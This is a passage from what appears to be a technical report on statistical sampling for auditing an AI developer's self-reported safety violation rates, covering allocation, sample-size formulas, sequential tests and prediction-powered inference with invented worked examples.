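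Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of audits among groups to give the estimate the smallest variance when every audit costs the same. Each group's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome with rate p. In the invented example, 80% of the 2,000 flagged sessions are violations, so the product is 2,000 × 0.4 = 800. About 0.34% of the 998,000 unflagged sessions are violations, so their product is about 58,000. The flagged group should therefore get about 1.4% of the audits, or 27 out of 2,000.

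| Invented example: division of 2,000 audits | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (percentage points) | Variance compared with simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 4 | about 1,996 | 0.158 | – |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 4 | 1,996 | 0.136 | 25% lower |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 27 | 1,973 | 0.132 | 30% lower |
| Strata, equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.184 | 36% higher |

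Most of the gain comes from using strata at all. A simple random sample might include one flagged session or eight, which would shift the estimate. Stratification removes this variation because the auditor already knows how many sessions the developer flagged. Splitting the audits equally between flagged and unflagged sessions is worse than not stratifying, since it takes nearly a thousand audits away from the unflagged sessions, where they are needed more.

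Suppose the auditor uses the Neyman allocation and finds 22 violations among the 27 flagged sessions and seven among the 1,973 unflagged ones. Each audited flagged session represents about 74 flagged sessions, and each audited unflagged session represents about 506 unflagged ones. The estimated total is 22 × 74 + 7 × 506, or about 5,170 violations, a rate of 0.52%. Without these weights, the auditor would divide 29 by 2,000 and report 1.45%, nearly three times the weighted estimate.

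The unflagged group accounts for about 99% of the remaining variance. It holds most of the violations, but they are so rare there that the auditor can expect to find only about seven. Each one found adds 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, so finding ten instead of seven by chance would raise it by 0.15 points. The flagged group contributes a standard error of only about 0.015 points because it makes up 0.2% of all sessions.

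Checking only what the developer has flagged is therefore a mistake, although it is the easiest way to find violations. An auditor who examined all 2,000 flagged sessions would confirm 1,600 violations and learn nothing about the other 3,400. Farahat found the same pattern in real data. When the language model labelled a job as remote, it was right about 95% of the time, judging by the text of the advertisement, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote.

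The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance and has to estimate them from a pilot sample. These estimates can be badly wrong when violations are rare. In the invented example, a pilot of 300 unflagged sessions has a more than one-in-three chance of containing no violations. An auditor who relied on that result alone would estimate the group's standard deviation as zero and assign every remaining audit to the flagged group. Farahat prevents this by assuming, when a pilot finds no errors, that the error rate could be as high as three divided by the number of cases read. Here that is 1%, which would put 16 audits in the flagged group and 1,984 in the unflagged one. This split is only negligibly less precise than the ideal one.

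To reduce the variance further, the auditor has to divide the unflagged sessions into groups. Suppose the auditor in the invented example has software that picks out 50,000 suspicious unflagged sessions, which contain 2,400 of the 3,400 missed violations. The best allocation would then be about 506 audits in the suspicious group, 1,456 in the rest of the unflagged sessions and 38 in the flagged group. The variance would be 64% lower than under simple random sampling. In simulations by Ao and colleagues, concentrating audits where the automatic judge was least reliable roughly halved the total cost of choosing the best system, compared with auditing at a uniform rate.

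This is a safe way to use suspicions about risk, because every session keeps a known chance of selection. If the software were useless, so that the suspicious group had no more missed violations than any other 50,000 unflagged sessions, the estimate would still be unbiased. With the same allocation, its variance would be about 14% lower than under simple random sampling because of the developer's flags.

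## How large the audit sample must be

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on whether the goal is to find at least one violation, to certify that the violation rate is below a limit, or to estimate the rate to a given precision. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for inspecting traded plants for pests, lists these as separate objectives. In the invented example, where the true rate is 0.50%, about 600 randomly chosen sessions would very probably include a violation. Reliably certifying that the rate is below 1% would take about 3,100 sessions, and estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,100.

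### Finding at least one violation

Suppose a share p of a long list of sessions are violations. Each random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability C of finding at least one violation, the auditor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and takes logarithms:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a rate of 1% and a 95% chance, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 299 after rounding up.

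| True violation rate | 90% chance of finding one | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% (invented example) | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Detecting a violation that is ten times rarer takes a sample about ten times larger. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more cases. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts a 90–95% chance even for the most sensitive nuclear material, because the benefit of further measurements diminishes quickly.

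Small samples are enough only when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers about work their AI systems produced, to check that a human understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance, and the paper recommends using warning signs to choose projects when failures are that rare.

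When the list is short, each case the auditor checks noticeably shrinks what remains. Suppose d of the N cases are violations. Each of them escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to an acceptable miss probability β gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For 1,000 sessions with ten violations and β = 5%, the approximation gives a sample size of 259 instead of 299. It can slightly overestimate the sample needed. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation gives the same sample size or one up to three items smaller in all cases relevant to nuclear inspection.

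For the hypothetical developer's million sessions, the short-list formula gives a sample of 599, almost the same as for an infinite list. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US government's audit office, says a sample need not be a certain percentage of the population. If 1% of sessions contain violations, checking 2% of 1,000 sessions has about an 18% chance of finding one, while checking 2% of a million sessions is practically certain to find one.

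The required sample size depends much more on the number of bad cases than on the length of the list. If one session in a million were catastrophic, the auditor would have to check 950,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when a thief can choose how many items to tamper with. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) consider a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium from a pond of 2,500 fuel assemblies that hold 2 kg each. If the thief empties four assemblies, inspectors must check 1,094 for a 90% chance of catching one. If the thief takes part of the fuel from 14, 379 checks are enough, but each needs a much slower instrument. A plan that covers every such strategy takes about 53 hours of measurement, which they consider unrealistic.

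### Certifying that the rate is below a limit

A sample with no violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. The usual standard error formula gives zero in this case, so the confidence interval would run from 0% to 0%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a tool of the same name for estimating how many documents match a description, warns against reporting such an interval.

When an audit of n cases finds no failures, the auditor can report the highest failure rate that is still credible. At the 95% level, this is the rate p at which a sample of n cases would have a 5% chance of containing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln(0.05) is close to 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

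The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an AI evaluation method produced no false alarms in a test on 20 components. The exact upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. The method passed because the paper had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but the result does not show that the method never gives false alarms.

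Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public tests of AI safety. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model's rate of harmful responses is below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time. Even on the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examines, which has 2,100 prompts, the same model would give none 12% of the time.

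The 95% confidence level isn't the probability that the system is safe. Suppose someone thinks a model's true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would reduce the probability of the higher one to about 7%. Kaur concludes that, for sufficiently rare harms, developers need evidence other than larger benchmarks.

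Finding a violation raises the upper bound but doesn't make certification impossible. After one violation, the bound is the rate at which a sample would contain no more than one violation 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/n. The table extends this to three violations. The last two columns are for a standard with a limit of 1%, which the invented developer meets, and an auditor who decides in advance how many violations to allow.

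| Violations | 95% upper bound | Bound for 1,000 sessions | Sessions needed to certify a rate below 1% | Chance that the invented developer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.77% | 773 | 46% |

All four plans give a developer with a violation rate of exactly 1% no more than a 5% chance of passing, but they can also fail a developer that complies. The plan that allows no violations requires the fewest sessions, but it would fail the invented developer nearly four times in five, even though that developer's rate is half the limit. To pass that developer 95% of the time, the auditor would need to check about 3,140 sessions and allow up to 22 violations.

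European rules for approving batches of measuring instruments limit both errors. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) finds the smallest sample that gives at most a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 1% defective instruments and at most a 5% chance of accepting one with 7%. For very large batches, the inspector checks 109 instruments and accepts the batch if no more than three fail. That sample is far smaller than 3,140 because 1% and 7% are much easier to tell apart than 0.5% and 1%.

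Comparing two systems takes even more cases than certifying one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each system. A developer could therefore have enough data to show that its new model's harm rate is below 1%, but too little to show that the model is safer than the old one.

### Estimating the rate

For a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error E either side of the estimate, E = z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z = 1.96. Solving for n gives:

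n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ E²

For the invented developer, p = 0.005 and E = 0.001, which gives a sample of about 19,100 sessions. At ten minutes per session, the review would take more than 3,000 hours. Halving the margin to ±0.05 percentage points would quadruple the sample to about 76,400, which is more than 5% of the sessions on the list. GAO recommends a correction above that threshold. Dividing the sample size by 1 + n/N reduces it to about 71,000.

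A margin of ±0.1 points is a fifth of the true rate. When violations are rare, relative precision depends mostly on how many the sample contains. The sample of 19,100 sessions would contain about 96, and any random sample needs roughly that many for a margin of a fifth of the true rate. At a rate of 0.01%, finding 96 violations would take about 960,000 sessions.

The auditor has to put a value of p into the formula before knowing it. If the developer's published rate is biased, using it can make the audit too small to measure the bias well. In the invented example, the published rate of 0.20% gives a sample of only about 7,700 sessions, and the actual margin would be ±0.16 points. GAO suggests assuming 50% when there is no other estimate, which is safe but gives a sample of 960,400 sessions before any correction for the length of the list. It also suggests a preliminary sample of at least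 30 cases, but in the example a pilot that small would usually contain no violations.

An item-by-item report can reduce the number of audits because the developer's verdicts already explain some of the variation between sessions, as the next section describes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the required sample falls by a fraction approximately equal to the square of the correlation between the reported and true verdicts. In the invented example, the correlation is about 0.50, so the required sample falls by about a quarter, from 19,100 audits to 14,250.

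The formula covers only sampling error. When Fogliato and colleagues regenerated their conversations with GPT-5.5 from the same 120 scenarios, the compliance rate ranged from 82% to 87%. More conversations would average out much of this variation but would not remove the differences between AI judges.

### When the auditor misses violations

So far the auditor has recognised every violation in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share q of them, and never mistakes a harmless session for a violation, the rate of recognised violations is q × p. The formula for finding one becomes:

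n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − qp)

The plant inspection standard uses the same correction and gives 80% as an example of q. At that value, the auditor needs 748 sessions instead of 598 for a 95% chance of finding a violation in the invented developer's log. For certification, the auditor divides the upper bound by q, so 1,000 clean sessions would establish a rate below about 0.37% instead of 0.30%. For estimation, the auditor divides the observed rate by q, and the sample needed for a margin of ±0.1 percentage points rises to about 23,900.

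For a short list, the chance of missing all d violations becomes (1 − qn/N)ᵈ, where n of the N items are checked and q is the chance that a check detects a violation. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. If there were five weapons, a perfect inspection of a random tenth of the satellites would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. With Huber's proposed instrument, which can miss a weapon, the chance falls to 37%.

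These corrections rely on a good estimate of q. If the auditor assumed 80% but recognised only 60%, the corrected estimate for the invented developer would average 0.375%, however many sessions the auditor read.

A larger sample also won't help an auditor find a kind of violation they never recognise. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes the same limit in nuclear inspection. If an instrument sometimes misses a theft, inspectors can compensate by checking more items, but they need a more sensitive instrument to detect a theft smaller than the first one's typical error. An AI auditor could similarly check most of the sample quickly and examine a random part of it much more thoroughly.

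### Cases that resemble one another

Prompts written from one template tend to fail together, so a sample of them holds less information than its size suggests. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. Take a family of m cases, each with variance σ², in which any two cases have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

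mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose an audit uses m prompts from each template, and the results within a template have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of a template's total is then mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mσ² if the results were uncorrelated. The ratio of the two, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and the auditor divides the number of prompts by it to get the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test with 500 prompts is only as precise as one with about 147 independent prompts.

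Writing more prompts from the same templates soon stops helping. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, even with a million prompts. This is too few to certify a rate below 1%, which takes 299 even with no violations. (Kaur notes that using an effective sample size in such a bound is only an approximation. A more exact method models how the violation rate varies between families.)

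Repeated runs of one prompt can be even more alike. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied AI systems that generate several answers to a question and submit the one that a scoring program rates highest. When the systems chose from 64 answers, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the submitted answer was correct. Two runs on one question would then have a correlation of about 0.75, and five runs per question would give a design effect of 4. An auditor who cares only about the questions on the list can avoid the between-question variance by running each question equally often.

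Developers rarely publish enough data to calculate the design effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which tested 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. For four prompts (1.2%), at least one response was more harmful than a standard refusal. The report doesn't give the total number of such responses, which could be anywhere from four to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

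An auditor who samples individual sessions at random from a log can estimate the rate in that log without correcting for clustering, even if many sessions come from the same customer. The correction is needed when the auditor samples customers and reads several sessions from each. In the invented example, with ten sessions per customer and a within-customer correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises the required sample from 19,100 to about 36,300 sessions. Judges who tend to make the same mistakes create a similar problem, which a later section covers.

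### Stopping early

Auditors can often save work by looking at results as they come in. If the only aim is to find a violation, the auditor can stop at the first one. In the invented example, an auditor who stopped at the first violation or after 598 clean sessions would read about 190 sessions on average.

The auditor shouldn't then estimate the violation rate by dividing one by the number of sessions read. An audit that found its first violation in the tenth session would give an estimate of 10%. Over many audits of the invented developer, the estimates would average about 2.7%, more than five times the true rate.

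Extending the sample after finding violations can also make certification less reliable. Suppose the auditor plans to check 299 sessions against the 1% limit, finds one violation, and extends the sample to 473, where one violation is acceptable. After a second violation the auditor extends it to 628, and after a third to 773. A developer whose true violation rate is exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests if it is chosen in advance, but about an 11% chance of passing if the auditor moves from one to the next.

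Restarting the count after each violation is worse. A developer with a violation rate of 2%, twice the limit, would need about 21,000 sessions on average to produce 299 clean ones in a row. An auditor who kept waiting for such a run would eventually certify any developer whose rate is below 100%. The International Plant Protection Convention forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly conducted sampling in the hope of a different result.

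Repeatedly testing whether an estimate differs from the developer's figure also makes a false alarm more likely. When the developer's figure is correct, a single test at the 95% confidence level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing at five equally spaced points during the audit, and stopping at the first apparent difference, raises this to about 14%, and testing at ten points raises it to about 19%.

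A simple correction is to divide the permitted error equally among the planned looks. With five looks, the auditor would use a 99% confidence level at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows the auditor to look after every case. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with an error rate of about 5% either way. The auditor keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

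- Each violation adds ln(0.01 ÷ 0.005), or about 0.693.
- Each clean session subtracts about 0.00504, because ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995) ≈ −0.00504.
- The auditor certifies the developer if the score falls to −2.94 and refuses if it rises to 2.94.

With no violations, certification takes 585 sessions, and each violation adds about 140 more. The hypothetical developer would need about 1,700 sessions on average, compared with 3,140 for a fixed sample with similar error rates, though a single audit can, by chance, need more sessions than the fixed sample. A developer with a 5% violation rate would usually fail within the first 200 sessions.

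Choosing a result after seeing all of them also requires a correction. In Sarkar and Baichoo's study, a reader might look at the accuracy for every number of answers from 1 to 64 and choose the best setting, so the margins of error must hold for all 64 settings at once. On 100 questions, an audit with a fixed sample size needed 192,000 generated answers to keep all the margins within about three percentage points. An audit that could stop early, using intervals that stay valid each time the results are checked, needed 79,133. Part of this reduction came from running every question equally often and using intervals that account for the resulting lower variance, so early stopping alone would reduce the number less.

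## Combining an audit sample with item-by-item self-reports

An auditor could estimate the violation rate from a random sample using only their own verdicts. With 2,000 audits in the invented example, that estimate would have a standard error of 0.158 percentage points. The difference estimator reduces the standard error to 0.138 points by also using the developer's verdicts on the 998,000 sessions the auditor never reads.

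### How the difference estimator works

Let F be the developer's verdict on a session and Y the auditor's, with 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation. The correction, Y − F, is +1 if the developer missed a violation, −1 if it flagged a harmless session, and 0 if the two verdicts agree. The estimate is:

estimated rate = (average of F over all sessions) + (average of Y − F over the audit sample)

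Suppose the auditor in the invented example finds 12 violations in 2,000 sessions. The developer had flagged five of them, missed seven, and flagged one harmless session. The corrections add up to 7 − 1 = 6, an average of 0.30 percentage points over the 2,000 sessions. Adding this to the published rate of 0.20% gives a corrected estimate of 0.50%.

The audit alone would have given an estimate of 12 ÷ 2,000 = 0.60%. That is too high because the sample happened to contain six flagged sessions, while a sample of this size contains four on average. The difference estimator adjusts for the two extra flagged sessions, since the auditor knows how many sessions the developer flagged in the whole log.

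The proof that the estimate is right on average takes two lines:

1. In a simple random sample every session is equally likely to appear, so the sample's average correction is, on average, the log's average correction, which is the true rate minus the reported rate.
2. Reported rate + (true rate − reported rate) = true rate.

Neither line depends on the quality of the developer's verdicts. If the developer flagged sessions at random, the estimate would still be unbiased, though less precise. The auditor also doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so the estimate avoids the instability of the detector formula when violations are rare. Farahat used the same estimator to correct the labels on job advertisements, partly because it stays valid when the label's errors are related to the outcome under study. The errors were related in that case because the language model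 tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs.

The proof relies on three premises. The first is that the auditor selects sessions at random. If some sessions are more likely to be drawn than others, the auditor has to weight each correction by the inverse of the session's probability of being drawn.

The developer must also finalize its verdicts before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, it could change the sampled verdicts to match the auditor's, which would make every correction zero and return the estimate to 0.20%. A developer might accidentally cause a milder version of this problem by training its detector on sessions the auditor had already judged and then using the same sessions to estimate the corrections. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow.

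Finally, the auditor's verdicts must be accurate. What the estimator gets right on average is the rate that this auditor would have found by judging every session. An auditor who recognises only 80% of violations would get 0.40% on average in the invented example, however good or bad the developer's flags were. (A violation that both of them overlook produces a correction of zero, a problem that a later section covers.)

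### Why the gain is modest

In the invented example, the corrections are +1 for 3,400 sessions, −1 for 400 and 0 for the rest. Their average is 0.003 and their average square is 0.0038, so their variance is 0.0038 − 0.003² ≈ 0.00379. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives the standard error of 0.138 percentage points. The auditor's verdicts alone have a variance of 0.005 × 0.995 ≈ 0.00498, which gives a standard error of 0.158 points by the same calculation.

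When violations are rare, each variance is roughly the share of sessions with a non-zero value. The non-zero values are the 5,000 violations for the audit alone and the 3,800 developer errors for the difference estimator. The variance therefore falls by about 24%, so 2,000 audits combined with the self-reports are about as precise as 2,620 audits alone. The gain is small because the developer missed 68% of the violations, and auditors can still find those only by chance.

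By the same reasoning, the difference estimator does harm when false flags outnumber the violations that the developer caught. There are then more errors than violations, so the auditor would do better to ignore the flags.

### Choosing how much weight to give the self-report

A compromise is to use the self-report at less than full strength. With a weight λ, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (average of Y over the audit sample) + λ × (average of F over all sessions − average of F over the audit sample)

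Setting λ = 0 gives the audit alone, and λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the term in brackets is zero on average. The variance, for a log much larger than the sample, is:

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] ÷ n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) ÷ Var(F). That value gives a variance of Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.

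In the invented example, the covariance is 0.00159 and the variance of F is 0.001996, so the best weight is about 0.80. The squared correlation is about 0.25, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 0.136 points. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is the violation rate among flagged sessions minus the rate among unflagged ones, here 80% − 0.34%. When violations are rare, this weight nearly equals the share of flags that are correct.

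The table compares the hypothetical developer's detector with three others. Every row has 5,000 violations in a million sessions, and the estimate from the audit alone has a standard error of 0.158 percentage points.

| Invented example: detector | Violations caught | False flags | Standard error with λ = 1 (points) | Best λ | Standard error with best λ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 1,600 | 400 | 0.138 | 0.80 | 0.136 |
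| More sensitive | 4,500 | 400 | 0.067 | 0.92 | 0.066 |
| More false flags | 1,600 | 4,800 | 0.202 | 0.25 | 0.151 |
| Flags at random | 10 | 1,990 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.158 |

A detector that caught 90% of violations would make 2,000 audits as informative as about 11,000 without it. Reducing λ limits the harm from a detector with many false flags, but it can't add information that the flags don't contain.

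*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) ranks automatic measures of translation quality by squared correlation, since this is roughly the share of audits saved. Because the correlation is squared, even a measure that tends to disagree with human judges can save work, though the best λ is then negative.

### Planning an audit with the power formulas

An auditor planning a sample doesn't know ρ but may be able to guess the detector's performance. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the true rate p, the sensitivity and the specificity are enough to calculate ρ. The detector formula uses them to give the share of cases flagged. The variance of F is (share flagged) × (1 − share flagged), and the covariance is sensitivity × p − p × (share flagged).

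Their formulas then give the sample needed to detect a gap between the true rate and some reference value, such as the developer's published rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size Δ at the 95% confidence level, with a large log and the best weight:

n = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) × (2.80 ÷ Δ)²

In the invented example the gap is 0.30 percentage points. The auditor would need about 4,340 audits without the developer's verdicts and about 3,230 with them. With 2,000 audits and the best weight, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 60%.

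Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on three medical datasets. In one, a model predicted blood pressure from age, body measurements and other characteristics with a squared correlation of 0.26, similar to the invented developer's. The number of patients who had to be measured fell from 187 to 142, a 24% reduction.

The melanoma dataset is a more worrying precedent for safety audits because only 1.8% of its images showed the disease. The best image classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time, but its squared correlation with the diagnosis was below 0.05, and the required sample fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. Good ranking isn't enough when nearly all cases are harmless, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

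In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) achieved larger gains, cutting the variance by about half in two audits of whether medical models work equally well for different groups of patients. Their method predicts each unknown outcome from the model's score and other facts about the patient. An auditor of AI agents could similarly combine the developer's flags with facts such as session length or the tools the agent used, if these are available for the whole log.

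The required audit sample also depends on the size of the log. In the third dataset, a model told two types of pancreatic cell apart almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.98, but the required sample fell only from 785 to 306. The researchers had assumed only 500 further cells with predictions, so the average prediction was uncertain. Having verdicts on a million sessions largely removes this source of error for a developer. If the target is the rate in that log alone, the average self-report is known exactly.

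### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long combined a cheap measurement on many units with an expensive one on a few. In double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, they draw the few from the many. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the difference estimator to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. The version with λ estimated from the sample is the generalised regression estimator.

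In machine learning, the method is called prediction-powered inference, after the paper of that title by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). They used a model's predictions in place of self-reports and a small set of trusted labels in place of an audit, and called the average correction a "rectifier". They acknowledged that for averages their method is the difference estimator, and they extended it to other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients. Later that year, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight λ and a rule for choosing it from the data.

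The older literature is still useful to auditors, particularly for comparing groups. Mozer shows that using one average correction for two groups biases the estimated difference between them if the predictions are worse in one group than in the other. Suppose the invented developer has two products with 500,000 sessions each and reports a violation rate of 0.20% for both, but the true rates are 0.30% and 0.70%. An auditor who added an average correction of 0.30 percentage points to both would estimate 0.50% for each and wrongly conclude that they were equally safe, and auditing more sessions would make that conclusion look more certain.

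The remedy is to estimate a separate correction for each product. If the auditor divides the 2,000 audits equally between the two products, each estimate uses only 1,000, so an auditor who wants to compare products or model versions should plan a larger sample.

### When tuning the weight backfires

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". That guarantee applies to very large samples. With a small sample, the auditor has to estimate λ from the same audits that were too few to give a precise violation rate, and a bad estimate adds error.

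Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for data that follow a bell curve, the combination beats the audit alone only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is greater than 1/√(n − 2). Many statisticians prefer to estimate λ by cross-fitting, which estimates the weight for each half of the sample from the other half and averages the two results. This raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

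| Audits | Minimum correlation, λ from the whole sample | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These thresholds assume that the data follow a bell curve, which rare violations do not. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact formula for cross-fitting that works for any kind of data. With a correlation of 0.50, the thresholds suggest that the invented developer's flags help from the twelfth audit onwards, but the exact formula gives a break-even point of about 2,240 audits. With 2,000 audits, the tuned estimate has a variance about 3% higher than the audit alone, while setting λ = 1 makes the variance 24% lower.

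This happens because each half of the sample contains only 1.6 correctly flagged violations on average. In this version of the method, a half with none gives a weight of about zero, and a half with three gives about 1.5. Tuning would not outperform λ = 1 until the sample reached roughly 34,000 audits, because the best weight, 0.80, is only slightly better than 1.

Estimating λ from the whole sample and then using it on that sample biases the resulting estimate, by about −0.04 percentage points in the invented example with 2,000 audits. The usual variance formula also treats the estimated λ as known, so it always gives a narrower interval than the audit alone, even when the true error is larger. In a test by Mani and colleagues on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

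An auditor can avoid both problems by fixing the weight λ before drawing the main sample. The best weight is close to the share of flags that are correct, which is easy to measure separately. In the invented example, where that share is 80%, an estimate from 100 random flagged sessions would be within about eight percentage points of it 95% of the time, and an error of that size in λ hardly matters. Alternatively, the auditor can sample flagged and unflagged sessions in proportion to their numbers, which gives the same standard error of 0.136 points and doesn't require choosing a weight.

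### Intervals when the audit finds few errors

The usual 95% interval relies on the average correction being approximately normally distributed across repeated samples, which is a poor approximation when a few sessions determine the result. The table shows how often the interval from the difference estimator with λ = 1 would contain the true rate in the invented example.

| Audits | Developer errors in the sample, on average | Chance that the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate |
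|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1 | 68% |
| 500 | 1.9 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 93% |

With 300 audits, there is a 32% chance that the sample contains no developer errors. Every correction and the estimated standard error would then be zero. The auditor would report a violation rate of exactly 0.20% with no uncertainty, which would appear to confirm the published figure.

Even with 2,000 audits, the interval lies entirely below the true rate about 7% of the time and entirely above it less than 1% of the time. In a safety audit, an interval that is too low is the more dangerous error because it makes the system look safer than it is. When a sample happens to contain few missed violations, the estimate is too low and its standard error is too small, so the interval is too narrow just when the estimate is furthest below the true rate.

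Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found the same weakness in real data on credit card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, so their smallest random samples contained about 5.6 frauds on average. With those samples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, whether or not the estimates used a model's predictions. When the researchers also used the model to choose which transactions to check, coverage fell to between 63% and 82%, depending on the method.

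They suspect that the cause was fraud the model didn't recognise. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the sampling rule rarely selected them. A sample with none of them would understate both the fraud rate and the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimates were still unbiased because every transaction had a known, positive chance of selection. An auditor who concentrates on suspicious sessions can therefore have an unbiased estimate and still report a misleading interval.

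Some intervals don't rely on the normal approximation. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) compared several upper bounds on simulated data and found that this approximation could fail when the true average was small. For yes-or-no data it recommends exact binomial bounds, the kind used earlier to certify that a rate is below a limit. These bounds suit the auditor's own verdicts but not the corrections, which can be −1, 0 or +1.

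Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, recommends an interval for this kind of data that the statistician Gaffke proposed. A 2026 proof by Vlassis and Thomas established that a 95% interval of this type contains the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size, provided the cases are independent draws. That is a safe assumption for 2,000 random sessions out of a million. For corrections, the lower limit works as follows:

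1. Add one imaginary session with the worst possible value, −1.
2. Give all the sessions random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely, and calculate the weighted average correction.
3. Repeat the second step many times and take the value that 2.5% of the averages fall below.

The upper limit is the point that 2.5% of the averages exceed when an imaginary session with the value +1 is included. The imaginary session keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when the real corrections are all zero. Abraham provides software that calculates the limits without simulation.

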